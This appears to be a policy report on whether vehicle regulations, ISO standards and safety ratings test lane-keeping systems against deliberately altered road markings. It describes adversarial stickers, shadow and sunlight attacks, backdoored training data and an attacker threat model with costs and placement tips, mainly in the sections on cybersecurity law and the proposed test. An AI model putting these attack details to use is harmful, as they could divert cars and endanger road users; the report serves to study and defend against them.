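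A list of future topics from spring 2026 includes remote assistance and a common vocabulary for operating conditions, but not misleading roads. The agenda for the working group's next meeting, from 7 to 11 December, is closer to this subject. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it includes hazards that arise without any fault, how to assess the "competent and careful" standard, and end-to-end systems. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the group has until January 2029 to submit final drafts of the next amendments.

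### A safety case has no common pass mark

Japan's representative explained to the World Forum in March that the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line performance metric".

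This approach is better suited to altered markings than a fixed test, which an attacker can read and work around. A safety case has to cover every foreseeable hazard, including those unknown when the rules were written. The assessor can ask about newly published research and choose test markings that the manufacturer has not seen.

The disadvantage is that two authorities can accept very different evidence for the same claim. One might accept 60 drives over 60 different false lines without a lane departure, and another might require 300. A system that fails on 5 per cent of such lines has about a 5 per cent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of passing all 60 drives. A system that fails on only 1 per cent has about the same chance of passing all 300. The first authority could therefore approve a system that fails five times as often as one the second would probably reject.

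The draft guidance does little to narrow this gap. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed judging scenario coverage by the operating environment, the vehicle's driving skills, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, and acknowledged that none of these is enough alone. Another Commission proposal, on tests of how the vehicle falls back to a safe state, removed references to the number of test users and to statistical methods for choosing that number. Manufacturers would instead explain their choice of scenarios. The guidance cannot create obligations in any case.

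Under mutual recognition, the judgement of the authority that grants an approval is decisive. In reply to a question from Switzerland's representative, the United Kingdom's representative said that the rules on the competence of approval authorities apply only to authorities that grant an approval, not to those that receive one. Countries outside the system have more freedom, and China's representative said that China's national rules would add more detailed provisions to the global text.

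Fixed tests and safety cases can also be combined, and Regulation No 157 already does this with a minimum set of track tests, an audit and the option of extra tests. One compulsory drive over false lines, in a pattern and position that the authority chooses and does not announce in advance, would give every country the same minimum without limiting what the safety case has to cover.

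## Do cybersecurity and AI laws count an altered road as an attack?

It is unclear whether a law against cyber-attacks covers sticking a false line on a road, because this does not involve breaking into a computer. The UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity do not settle the question. The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions this type of attack, but its requirements do not apply directly to cars.

### The definition in Regulation No 155

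UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the cybersecurity requirements for type approval. It applies to any car, van, truck or bus with at least one electronic control unit, which in practice means every new vehicle of these types. It defines cybersecurity as the condition in which vehicles and their functions are "protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components".

The UNECE regulation defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. A false line easily fits this definition. But the regulation does not define "cyber", which in ordinary use suggests computers and networks.

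The words "to electrical or electronic components" could cover a false line, because the camera and its computer are electronic components and the line makes them produce a wrong result. But the line leaves both undamaged and working as designed, so a manufacturer could argue that it threatens the people in the car, not the components. The mention of "functions" weakens this argument, because the false line disrupts lane keeping, which is a function.

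### The list of threats

Annex 5 lists about 30 groups of threats that every manufacturer must consider. Most concern servers, software updates, stored data and communication links. None mentions cameras, lane markings or the road surface. Four entries come closest:

| Entry | Example in the annex | Does it cover a false line? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Faked messages, for instance from other vehicles or positioning satellites | Probably not, because paint sends no message |
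| 6.1 | "Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source" | Probably not, because the heading limits it to communication channels |
| 16.3 | "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" | Doubtful, because the heading concerns connectivity |
| 32.1 | "Manipulation of the information collected by a sensor" | Arguably |

VicOne, a vehicle security company, reads the connectivity group broadly, saying it typically involves attacks on sensors, among other things. Entry 32.1 is the stronger candidate for covering an altered road. Its example is a magnet used to tamper with the gearbox's Hall effect sensor, which measures magnetic fields. The magnet changes what the sensor measures without changing any software, just as a false line changes what the camera records.

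The magnet acts on the vehicle, whereas the line acts on the vehicle's surroundings. The heading of entry 32.1, "Physical manipulation of systems can enable an attack", favours the narrower reading, because a road is hardly a system in the vehicle. So does the mitigation UNECE lists for this entry, preventing and detecting unauthorised access, which would do nothing about tape on a road. UNECE suggests a more useful measure for the entries on falsified driving data, "correlating the data from different sources of information". Comparing the detected lane with a map would be an example.

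The UN has revised its explanations and examples of spoofing threats once, in a supplement that took effect in January 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The spoofing examples in the current text are still messages.

The list's wording therefore leaves it unclear whether manipulation through the surroundings is included. But the list is only a minimum, because paragraph 7.3.3 requires the manufacturer to assess the listed threats "as well as any other relevant risk". In practice, the manufacturer probably has to assess this kind of manipulation too. Researchers have made real cars leave their lane with stickers and with sunlight, so a manufacturer would find it hard to call the risk irrelevant, though it could still rate the risk as low.

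The regulation clearly covers one hybrid case, the backdoor attack. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes how someone tampers with the training data so that a network works normally until it sees a certain pattern. Researchers have used such an attack to produce wrong lane detections on a small test vehicle. The trigger may be a harmless-looking object, but the attacker has also corrupted the software, and several entries in Annex 5 address software corruption.

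### What the manufacturer must prove

The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to identify, assess, test and monitor risks. The certificate lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", take proportionate measures and test that they work. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered all the risks related to the listed threats.

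The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle. These tests are meant to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented, and they cover only a sample, focusing on risks rated high. A technical service would therefore drive over a false line only if the manufacturer had described a defence against one and the service chose to check it. The safety audit for emergency lane-keeping systems has the same weakness.

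Regulation No 155 does more than the lane-keeping rules to make authorities agree. Before granting its first approval, an authority must tell the others which methods and minimum performance levels it uses, and they have 14 days to comment. If they cannot resolve a disagreement, a UN working party must agree on a common interpretation, which every authority then has to apply. One authority could use this procedure to ask whether altered roads count as attacks, without any amendment to the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the amendments that the responsible expert group was reviewing in September 2026 concerned other subjects, including vehicles built in several stages and arrangements for approval authorities.

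The answer would matter most after the vehicles are sold. For cyber-attacks, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles until the last one of the type is off the road, whereas its annual reports on driver assistance end with production. It must report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that its defences still work. Its vehicles must also provide data for analysing attempted attacks. If a false line counted as an attack, the manufacturer would have a reason to store the lane lines the software detected, which are not on the minimum list of data for automated lane-keeping systems. Investigators could then tell whether a sticker or an inattentive driver was responsible, even after someone had removed the sticker.

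### ISO/SAE 21434

Most manufacturers prepare for this approval using ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. The British approval authority says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation No 155 correspond closely to it. The UN's guidance on interpreting the regulation also refers to the standard, and the World Forum updated that guidance in 2022 to match the standard's final version, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

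The standard deals with electrical and electronic systems, so it is similarly unclear whether it covers paint on a road. It sets out a process for analysing threats but does not prescribe any particular defence or test. Engineers who include the road surface in the analysis have to reach a decision about the hazard. If they leave it out, they can still complete every later step correctly, and the file will contain nothing about false lines.

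### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including certain safety components of products. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the attacks that providers must address where appropriate include adversarial examples. An input is adversarial because of its purpose, regardless of how it reaches the computer, so the dirt-like patch fits the term exactly. A line of tape laid to mislead cars fits fairly well. The article also requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies in a system's surroundings, which would include old lines left after roadworks.

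Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act does not bind carmakers directly. The Act divides the product laws it affects into two sections and puts vehicle approval in Section B. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, provides that "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply" to high-risk systems in Section B products.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, are supposed to reach vehicles through vehicle legislation. The EU's consolidated text of Regulation 2019/2144 for 2 August 2026 contains a new Article 11(3), which requires the European Commission to take those requirements into account when it adopts implementing acts on automated vehicles that concern AI safety components.

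This clause has little bearing on lane keeping. Article 11 covers only automated and fully automated vehicles, so it excludes driver assistance, and Article 7, the basis for the rules on emergency lane-keeping systems, has no such clause. The clause binds the Commission, not manufacturers, and only when the Commission writes new rules. The wording "taken into account" also leaves the Commission free to decide that existing cybersecurity approval is enough. UN regulations enter EU law through a different article, so the clause does not seem to apply when the EU adopts a UN text on automated driving.

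The link is stronger for machinery. The July amendment moved machinery into Section B too, but it requires the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into the machinery law, according to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products by 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide. The title of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists only the AI Act and the laws on civil aviation and machinery as amended, so it did not change Article 11(3). That clause has no deadline, but the Commission might treat the delay as a reason to wait.

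A change to the meaning of "safety component" could matter more, because Article 11(3) depends on that term. Under Recital 7 of the amending regulation, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience do not qualify. A manufacturer might therefore argue that an automated car's lane-detection network exists to automate driving. The counterargument is that keeping a car in its lane also prevents it from hitting oncoming traffic, so automation is not the network's sole purpose.

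Fernández Llorca and colleagues argued that AI at every level of an automated vehicle should count as a safety component, since a malfunction could endanger people. They were writing about the Act as the Commission proposed it in 2021, which expressly included components whose failure is dangerous, whatever their purpose. If intended purpose were the only test, the clearest safety component would be an emergency lane-keeping system, to which Article 11(3) does not apply.

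### What the EU's experts have said

A 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, treats altering a road as an attack. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues) gives paint on the road that misguides a car's navigation as a typical example. The first of its five attack scenarios covers altered, stickered or illuminated lane markings and signs. The report does not represent Commission policy, and it mentions Regulation No 155 mainly as a way to secure the supply chain.

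They rate the impact of this scenario as medium to high because it can kill people. They rate the risk of a cascade as low because it affects only cars that pass the spot, and they estimate that a road authority could restore the markings within hours of finding the alteration. By contrast, a false software update sent from a hacked server could reach a whole fleet. A manufacturer that ranks its risks this way would probably put altered markings low on its list, which would make the approval authority less likely to test them.

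Their countermeasures include training against adversarial examples, duplicate hardware, several kinds of sensor, comparison with digital maps and information sent by radio from the roadside. Duplicate hardware would add little because a second camera of the same kind would record the same false line. The map and the roadside information are more promising because they do not depend on the paint.

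Dede and colleagues also recommend that manufacturers check the security and robustness of AI components throughout their life, not just once during development. Lane detection needs these repeated checks because further training has made some detectors easier to mislead.

Testing for such attacks is difficult. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the Joint Research Centre tried to reproduce a published method for making printed patches that cause software to misread traffic signs. They had to fix faults in the published code and work out undocumented settings. Their version succeeded in 75 per cent of simulated variations of the image, close to the 78 per cent they obtained with the original code. With a different set of variations, success fell to 55 per cent.

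They then simulated errors in placing the patch and changes in how the camera sees it. The average success rate was 70 per cent without these changes, 35 per cent in brighter images and 23 per cent after a change of perspective. Several changes together reduced it to between 7 and 18 per cent. In a laboratory test on a real stop sign, a small change in camera angle was enough to make the patch fail.

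Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that an attacker could not easily carry out such an attack on a real road without considerable money and knowledge. This is good evidence about one method tested on a small sign-reading network. It is weaker evidence about lane markings, because the dirt-like patch was optimised over a whole sequence of views and a strip of tape needs no calculation. The attack is also difficult for authorities to reproduce, and a test that uses a badly reproduced patch will pass a vulnerable car.

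Fernández Llorca and colleagues, several of whom also work at the Joint Research Centre, propose that an auditor examine the model's design, test its robustness within the whole system and test whether the defences work. They want an independent auditor to have full access to the model, because an attacker with inside knowledge is the worst case. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed how much an attacker in such a test may change an image. Two auditors could therefore choose patterns of very different strength and reach opposite verdicts on the same car.

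One classification sorts threats into four levels, from a weakness in an AI method used for another task to an attack on a car in traffic. It puts a study of lines added to the road at the second level, which covers attacks that have fooled relevant software but no vehicle. The sticker and sunlight experiments would reach the third level, which includes tests on a real car in a safe place. Nobody has documented a fourth-level case involving lane markings.

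### Safety or security?

A manufacturer may leave a false line unaddressed if its safety engineers regard it as an attack and its security engineers regard it as a misreading of the road. Many AI engineers take the second view, regarding adversarial examples as "more of a performance issue than a security problem", according to Fernández Llorca and colleagues.

The texts give little support to the safety engineers' view. The audits for emergency lane keeping, driver assistance and automated lane keeping all cover a system that misunderstands its surroundings without having a fault, and they do not exempt misunderstandings that someone caused deliberately. The driver assistance audit also names cyber-attacks, so an altered line belongs in its documentation whether or not it counts as one. A manufacturer cannot rely on its separate cybersecurity approval instead, because Regulation No 155 "shall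 not restrict provisions or requirements of other UN Regulations".

The security engineers have a better case because they can point to the definition. But they still have to account for the phrase "any other relevant risk", and the assessor may know about more than hacking. UNECE requires authorities to employ people who understand vehicle risk assessment, and its examples of relevant knowledge include two safety standards as well as ISO/SAE 21434. One of those safety standards, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without a fault.

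Lane centring approved under Regulation No 79 alone is the exception. The regulation's 2018 audit text does not mention systems that misread the road without having a fault, and the cybersecurity rules leave it unclear whether an altered road counts as an attack. For these systems, both departments can leave out false lines and cite the text of the rules to justify it.

For the other systems, the safety and security departments can each analyse the hazard properly and rate the risk as low, and neither rating requires anyone to test a car on a false line. Safety engineers estimate how often a situation occurs, and they will find no recorded case of a false line laid to mislead cars. Security engineers consider how much effort an attack takes and how many cars it affects, and they will find that this one requires a visit to the site and affects one stretch of road. An authority that handles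 both approvals could ask the manufacturer which of the two files contains the analysis and what evidence besides the rating supports it.

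## Do voluntary standards and safety ratings test altered markings?

The published test conditions in the main voluntary standards and safety ratings do not include deliberately altered markings, though the standards give engineers a method for analysing them. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, gives systems that cope with unusual lines only a fraction of a point, based mostly on the manufacturer's own evidence.

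Manufacturers apply engineering standards while developing a car, often because safety auditors know the methods and expect to see them used. Safety ratings come later and help buyers compare cars. Neither usually determines whether a car may be sold.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes only the opening parts of its standards, such as scope and definitions, for free. Anyone can check what a standard covers, but to learn its detailed clauses, people have to buy the full text or rely on scholarly accounts.

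### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, addresses hazards that arise without any system failure. It covers emergency interventions and driving automation Levels 1 to 5, so it applies to every function that steers by lane lines.

Its central term is the triggering condition, a condition in a scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction by the system. A triggering condition does this only if the system already has a matching weakness. With a faded line, the chain might look like this:

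1. The lane detector needs more contrast than worn paint provides in low sun.
2. The car drives towards a low sun on a road with a faded right-hand line and a shiny tar seam beside it.
3. The detector takes the seam for the line, and the car steers towards the verge.
4. A cyclist is riding there, and the driver does not react in time.

The first step is the weakness, the second is the triggering condition and the third is the hazardous behaviour. Engineers can improve the detector, stop the system from steering in such light, or make the steering gentle enough for the driver to correct.

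The best-known part of the standard, which researchers often reproduce, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The line is faded, and the system detects it or hands over in time | The line is faded, and tests have shown that the car follows the tar seam |
| Unknown | The line is faded under a type of street lamp that nobody has tested, and the car would stay in its lane | The line is faded beside a pattern of shadows that nobody has considered, and the car would follow the shadows |

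The aim is to reduce both the known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers reduce the known group by changing the system. They reduce the unknown group by searching for new scenarios, and each hazardous one they find becomes known. Published research also makes hazards known. After the Tencent experiment, misleading stickers were a known hazard to anyone who follows the field.

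Test fleets can search for hazards by driving many kilometres. If a hazardous pattern of shadows occurs once in 10 million kilometres on average, a fleet that drives 1 million kilometres has a chance of 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 per cent, of meeting it. The fleet would have to drive about 30 million kilometres for a 95 per cent chance. No distance gives similar assurance about deliberate alterations, so engineers have to think of them or read about them.

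### Is a malicious alteration foreseeable?

ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only by people who use the vehicle, such as a driver who stops watching the road, so this does not include tape that someone else sticks on the asphalt. More importantly, the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. A company that classes an altered road as such a threat can leave it to the engineers who apply ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard.

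This exclusion is a weak reason for ignoring a false line made of tape. Road crews sometimes leave similar tape behind, so such a line is foreseeable whether or not anyone meant to mislead a vehicle.

The dirt-like patch is harder to classify because it matters only if someone makes it. A safety engineer could reasonably refer it to the cybersecurity team, which may also leave it out. Under ISO 21448, the best guide is whether something similar could occur by accident. If it could, the alteration belongs in the analysis. Otherwise, engineers can use the standard to justify leaving it out.

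### ISO/PAS 8800 and AI

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements ISO 21448 and the standard on faults, ISO 26262, for vehicle systems that contain AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can publish sooner than a full standard. It addresses cases in which an AI component's inadequate output causes the vehicle to behave dangerously.

Engineers are expected to turn robustness, among other properties, into safety requirements. For a lane detector, robustness means that the output should change little when the image changes in ways that do not move the lane, such as a different camera exposure, a dirty road or, in the extreme case, an adversarial pattern.

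Good results on ordinary variations are weak evidence that a system can handle optimised patterns, as the comparison of random and optimised patches on end-to-end planners showed. A manufacturer that adds only random noise, blur and dirt to its test images could therefore document good robustness for a system that an optimised pattern would still divert. The specification provides a structure for the safety argument but no common set of altered markings, so the strength of the evidence depends on which variations the manufacturer chooses.

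### Perception disturbances in ISO 34502

ISO 34502 (2022) provides a framework for testing automated driving systems with scenarios. It divides the causes of critical situations into three groups:

- Traffic disturbances come from other road users, such as a car that cuts in.
- Perception disturbances impair what the sensors and software detect, for example through rain, glare or a worn line.
- Vehicle disturbances affect how the car moves, for example through side wind or a slippery surface.

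A misleading marking is a perception disturbance, because the software misidentifies the lane even though the car's brakes, tyres and steering work normally and other road users behave as usual. The critical scenarios in UN Regulation No 157 are all traffic disturbances. The ISO scheme would treat a false line as seriously as a sudden cut-in, so an engineer who uses all three groups has to look for false lines too.

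Disturbances from different groups can also combine. A truck that cuts in may hide the real line for a second and leave only an old roadworks line in view, although each disturbance might be harmless alone.

The framework covers automated driving on limited-access highways, so it does not apply to emergency lane keeping or driver assistance. It also excludes cybersecurity. As with ISO 21448, a line left behind after roadworks is within its scope, but an identical line laid by an attacker arguably is not.

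### Standards for lane warning, lane keeping and autonomous products

Two older ISO standards, ISO 17361 for lane departure warning and ISO 11270 for lane keeping assistance, contain track tests. Manufacturers and suppliers use the standards as a common minimum for performance and a common set of terms.

Both standards cover systems that follow visible lane markings on highways and similar roads, and their tests use markings in good condition on a dry, flat surface. Both also exclude sections with temporary or irregular markings, such as roadworks, which leaves out the most common case of conflicting lines and any deliberate imitation of it. A system can therefore meet either standard without being tested on which of two conflicting lines it would follow.

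UL 4600, published by the American standards organisation UL, requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision, rather than setting a track test or pass mark. It lists topics that the manufacturer must cover or give reasons for leaving out. This makes it harder to overlook misleading surroundings, but an assessor still has to judge whether the evidence on a particular kind of false line is good enough. The standard is free to read online.

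### Euro NCAP's track tests

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) awards up to 20 points for lane support. Ten are for avoiding oncoming and overtaking cars and motorcycles, five for keeping the car on the road, and five for a system that drivers will accept.

The laboratories use solid lines, dashed lines and a road edge of grass or gravel. The lines must match one of the patterns in UN Regulation No 130, as in the approval test for emergency lane keeping, and the lane is 3.5 to 3.7 metres wide. The surface must have no visible moisture and the light must exceed 2,000 lux. The car's own shadow is the only strong one allowed across the test area, and the car must not be driven towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight.

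Like the approval conditions, these rules make results comparable, but they exclude the shadows, low sun and wet asphalt that caused trouble in the simulations and on the Dutch test track.

The road-edge test is more demanding than the approval rule. The car drifts towards the edge at 0.2 to 0.7 m/s and may go no more than 0.1 metres beyond it. A system that starts to act only at the edge would need a sideways deceleration of 0.5² / (2 × 0.1) = 1.25 m/s² to stop a drift of 0.5 m/s within that distance, three times the 0.42 m/s² that was enough for approval. The system also has to recognise grass or gravel, and a false line does not change where these begin.

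Euro NCAP also gives manufacturers a reason to develop road-edge detection, because a car must recognise and react to road edges to earn any of the five points for driver acceptance. But no test run includes a line that contradicts the edge, so a system that follows paint wherever it detects any can pass by using the edge only where paint is missing.

The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform at each combination of speed and drift, and Euro NCAP then picks a few combinations at random for the laboratory to drive (five in the road-edge test). Random selection stops a manufacturer from tuning a car to a few known runs, but only the speed and drift are unpredictable. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) adds variations for the tests with other vehicles, but for lane departure these change only the position of the other vehicle and the point of impact.

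The laboratory also switches off lane centring for all these tests. Euro NCAP assesses continuous steering in a separate protocol, *Assisted Driving*, so a good lane-departure score does not show whether a car that steers continuously would follow a false lane.

### An eighth of a point for unusual lines

Since 2026, Euro NCAP has also scored robustness, meaning how well a system performs when conditions differ from the standard test. For the road-edge scenario, four such variations, which Euro NCAP calls layers, share half a point:

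| Layer | Main evidence | Possible physical check |
|---|---|---|
| Lane boundaries of other colours, widths, types or curves | Manufacturer's field data | During a road drive, if Euro NCAP requests it |
| Rain, fog, dirt, dust, ice or moisture | Manufacturer's field data | None planned |
| Darkness | Manufacturer's field data | At 1 lux with high beams, if Euro NCAP requests it |
| Low sun | Manufacturer's field data | None planned |

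Each layer is therefore worth 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 points. A manufacturer whose system cannot handle unusual lines loses that much out of 20, or about 0.6 per cent of the lane-departure score, so the incentive to handle them is very small.

The evidence required can also be slight. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) requires at least three video clips per layer, each three to five seconds long, that show the system classifying the lane boundary correctly. The manufacturer chooses the clips. A car at 100 km/h covers about 420 metres in three five-second clips.

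The manufacturer also describes its test programme on the form, including the distance driven and the shares of dry, wet and snowy roads, but there is no field for the condition of the markings. The field for false positives covers only emergency braking for objects that are not there or not in the way, so a manufacturer can complete the form without counting how often its system steered away from a line that did not exist.

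Manufacturers may leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP accepts some loss of performance if the function remains at least partly available and the manufacturer gives a technical explanation supported by validation evidence. The assessment's stated purpose is to establish whether the manufacturer has made reasonable efforts, not to compare detection rates between makes, so it is closer to a safety audit than to a test.

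Longer recordings can reveal problems that selected clips would miss. Yang and colleagues suggest that consumer ratings could use their method, which needs no access to the manufacturer's software. They also recommend rating how often and for how long a system loses the lane. Citing earlier work, they note that there is no generally accepted way to evaluate lane keeping beyond the legal minimum.

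A working draft of the Euro NCAP scheme, reproduced in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* by Palao, Schram and colleagues, listed "degraded lines" among the variations for the road-edge scenario. The final protocol mentions colour, width, type and radius, but not degradation. Palao and colleagues do not explain this change, but they say in general that Euro NCAP kept only the variations that laboratories could control and repeat with reasonable effort. A worn line is hard to reproduce identically at several test tracks.

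The researchers found in early trials that most lane-support systems coped well with small changes in the car's path or the lane's shape. But they could not systematically measure the effect of different markings or darkness, and they expect the official tests from 2026 onwards to provide that evidence. Those tests will probably provide little of it if they rely mainly on clips chosen by manufacturers.

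One of the laboratories' trials did include misleading markings, but it tested emergency braking. They varied a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, to see whether clutter would stop the car from detecting the pedestrian. One variation was listed as cones or a "misleading road marking layout". The laboratories have not yet used misleading markings to test steering in the official programme.

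Palao and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is largely outside the scope of regulation. In its protocols from 2029 onwards, Euro NCAP plans to assess ranges of conditions instead of separate test points and to use more simulation.

### Easier corrections to override

The five points for driver acceptance may do more than the robustness layer to limit the harm from a false line, although Euro NCAP did not design them for that purpose. In the override test, the torque the driver has to apply must not exceed 3.0 newton-metres, with a tolerance of 0.5. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, 3.5 newton-metres is about 18 newtons at the rim. EU law allows 50 newtons, so a driver who notices that the car is correcting for a line that does not exist can stop it with roughly a third of that force.

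To earn the two points that depend on this limit, the manufacturer must also meet one of two smoothness criteria. The first caps how fast the steering wheel turns during a correction, at 20 to 40 degrees per second depending on the drift. The second limits where the car may end up in the lane two seconds after the correction. The EU rule on emergency lane keeping has no comparable limit.

The other three points are for systems that monitor the driver. If the driver is watching the road and steers as if leaving the lane on purpose, the system must suppress the correction or make it much easier to override. This helps with a false line, because an attentive driver who follows the real lane will appear to cross the false one deliberately. The rule does not apply when the system detects a road edge or a vehicle in the next lane, and an inattentive driver gets the full correction.

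### The US lane-keeping test

In the United States, NHTSA runs a rating programme for buyers, the New Car Assessment Program. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) added lane keeping assist to it. The test differs from the European ones mainly in its variety of markings and its number of runs:

| | EU approval test for emergency lane keeping | Euro NCAP road-edge test | US lane-keeping test |
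|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One type of solid line | Grass or gravel edge | Solid and dashed lines, white and yellow, and raised markers |
| Speed | 72 km/h | 50 to 80 km/h on the track, up to 100 km/h on the manufacturer's evidence | 72 km/h |
| Drift | 0.2 and 0.5 m/s | 0.2 to 0.7 m/s | 0.2 to 0.6 m/s |
| Furthest the car may go over | 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |
| Runs | 4 | 5 chosen at random | 50, all of which must succeed |

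The raised markers are small domes or blocks that some American states fix to the road instead of paint. Twenty of the 50 runs have a line on each side, so the laboratory can see whether a correction sends the car over the opposite line.

Because a system must pass every run, the test is hard for unreliable systems. If the runs were independent, a system that succeeds 95 per cent of the time would have about an 8 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁰) of passing all 50, compared with 81 per cent for the four runs of the EU test. Even a system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time would fail the test about two times in five. However, the 50 runs cover ten combinations of line and direction, and none includes worn, conflicting or false lines.

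NHTSA's one condition against needless corrections is that the system must not warn or steer while the car is in its lane and more than 0.75 metres from the line. The car in the earlier example has 0.85 metres on each side, so it would fail if it steered without cause in the middle of its lane. The EU approval test has no such condition. But the US laboratory measures the distance from a genuine line and puts nothing on the road that might provoke a false reaction.

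NHTSA does try to provoke unwanted interventions when it tests other functions. In the emergency braking test, the laboratory drives the car at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks trenches, and the car fails if it brakes at 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more. The blind spot intervention test includes a harmless lane change during which the system must not intervene. The lane-keeping test has no comparable run with a line that should not trigger the system.

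The test markings have changed little. NHTSA (2013) already used continuous white lines, broken yellow lines and raised markers at the same speed for its lane departure warning test. In the 2024 notice, NHTSA plans a harder lane-keeping test from late 2030, with higher speeds, curves or road edges, but does not list degraded markings among the additions. The date may change, because in August 2026 NHTSA proposed a new timetable for the whole programme, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026).

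The current test was due to start with model year 2026 cars, but NHTSA (2025) postponed it to model year 2027. Model year 2026 cars that meet the criteria can still earn a check mark on NHTSA's website, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*. They keep it for 2027 if no hardware or software change affects their test performance.

The Tesla Model Y was the first vehicle to pass all the new US driver-assistance tests, Reuters reported in May 2026 (*Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests*). The result applies to cars built from 12 November 2025. NHTSA was also investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving system might fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. The test result does not contradict the investigation, because the lane-keeping tests examine brief corrections at known markings,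 while the investigation concerns continuous steering in poor conditions.

### China's mandatory standard

China has adopted a binding standard, GB 47955—2026, for systems that steer and control speed together, which it calls combined driver assistance. The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026), published by the Chinese automotive news service Gasgoo. Gasgoo also reports that 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China have had such functions since the start of 2026.

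The standard went from public consultation to approval in less than a year. The committee released a draft in September 2025 and accepted comments until mid-November, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. The draft for approval was ready in April 2026. According to Gasgoo's *Draft for approval of mandatory national standard for safety requirements*, it covers passenger and goods vehicles and sets out a framework for design, testing and type approval.

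The standard distinguishes basic systems for a single lane, basic systems for several lanes, and navigation-assisted systems, which also follow a planned route. It sets rules for functions, data recording, the manufacturer's safety guarantees, the driver interface, and user instructions and training, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026).

These summaries do not describe the test markings or mention worn lines or deliberate changes to the road, but they are too short to show that the standard omits these subjects. The standard will have a stronger effect than a rating on any marking it does include, because a manufacturer can accept a lower Euro NCAP score but cannot sell a new vehicle type in China that fails a mandatory test. The data recording rules could also help after a crash if they require the car to store the lane lines its software detected.

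## What would a test for deliberately altered markings need to contain?

No regulation, standard or safety rating contains a test for deliberately altered markings, so the following specification is a proposal. It combines methods from published experiments with existing rules, especially UN Regulation No 171, which already lets an approval authority add its own tests. Where these sources give no figure, the proposed one is only a starting point for regulators.

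### The attacker

No test can cover every attacker, because someone with enough time and money could repaint the whole road. The specification therefore has to begin with a threat model that states what the attacker knows, can reach and can afford, and how noticeable the alteration may be.

The attacker assumed in published experiments varies widely. The one Sato and colleagues describe buys or rents the same car model as the target, reverse-engineers its software, and simulates how the car will move using the steering ratio and wheelbase from published specifications. The attacker prints the pattern at home on adhesive road-repair material and sticks it to the road late at night, posing as a road worker.

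The attacker in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* needs only a canopy on their own land, and the outdoor set-up cost less than $250. Location limits the attack more than cost does, because the method works best where the property faces east or west and the road runs north to south. The researchers put the usable hours in winter at 9 am to 4 pm.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* assumes someone who has already broken into the car's computers. That person could change the steering command directly, so the case belongs in the cybersecurity approval. A threat model for altered roads could use three levels:

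| Attacker | Knowledge of the system | Money and time at the site | Alterations to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal | None | A few hundred euros, a few minutes | Plain false lines, dark strips, projected lines |
| Prepared attacker | Can drive the same model and watch how it reacts | A few thousand euros, one night | Lines and shaped sunlight chosen by a search program |
| Expert | Has the detection software | Tens of thousands of euros, one night | Calculated dirt-like patches |

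A technical service can imitate the vandal with a roll of tape. To imitate the expert, it needs the manufacturer's cooperation.

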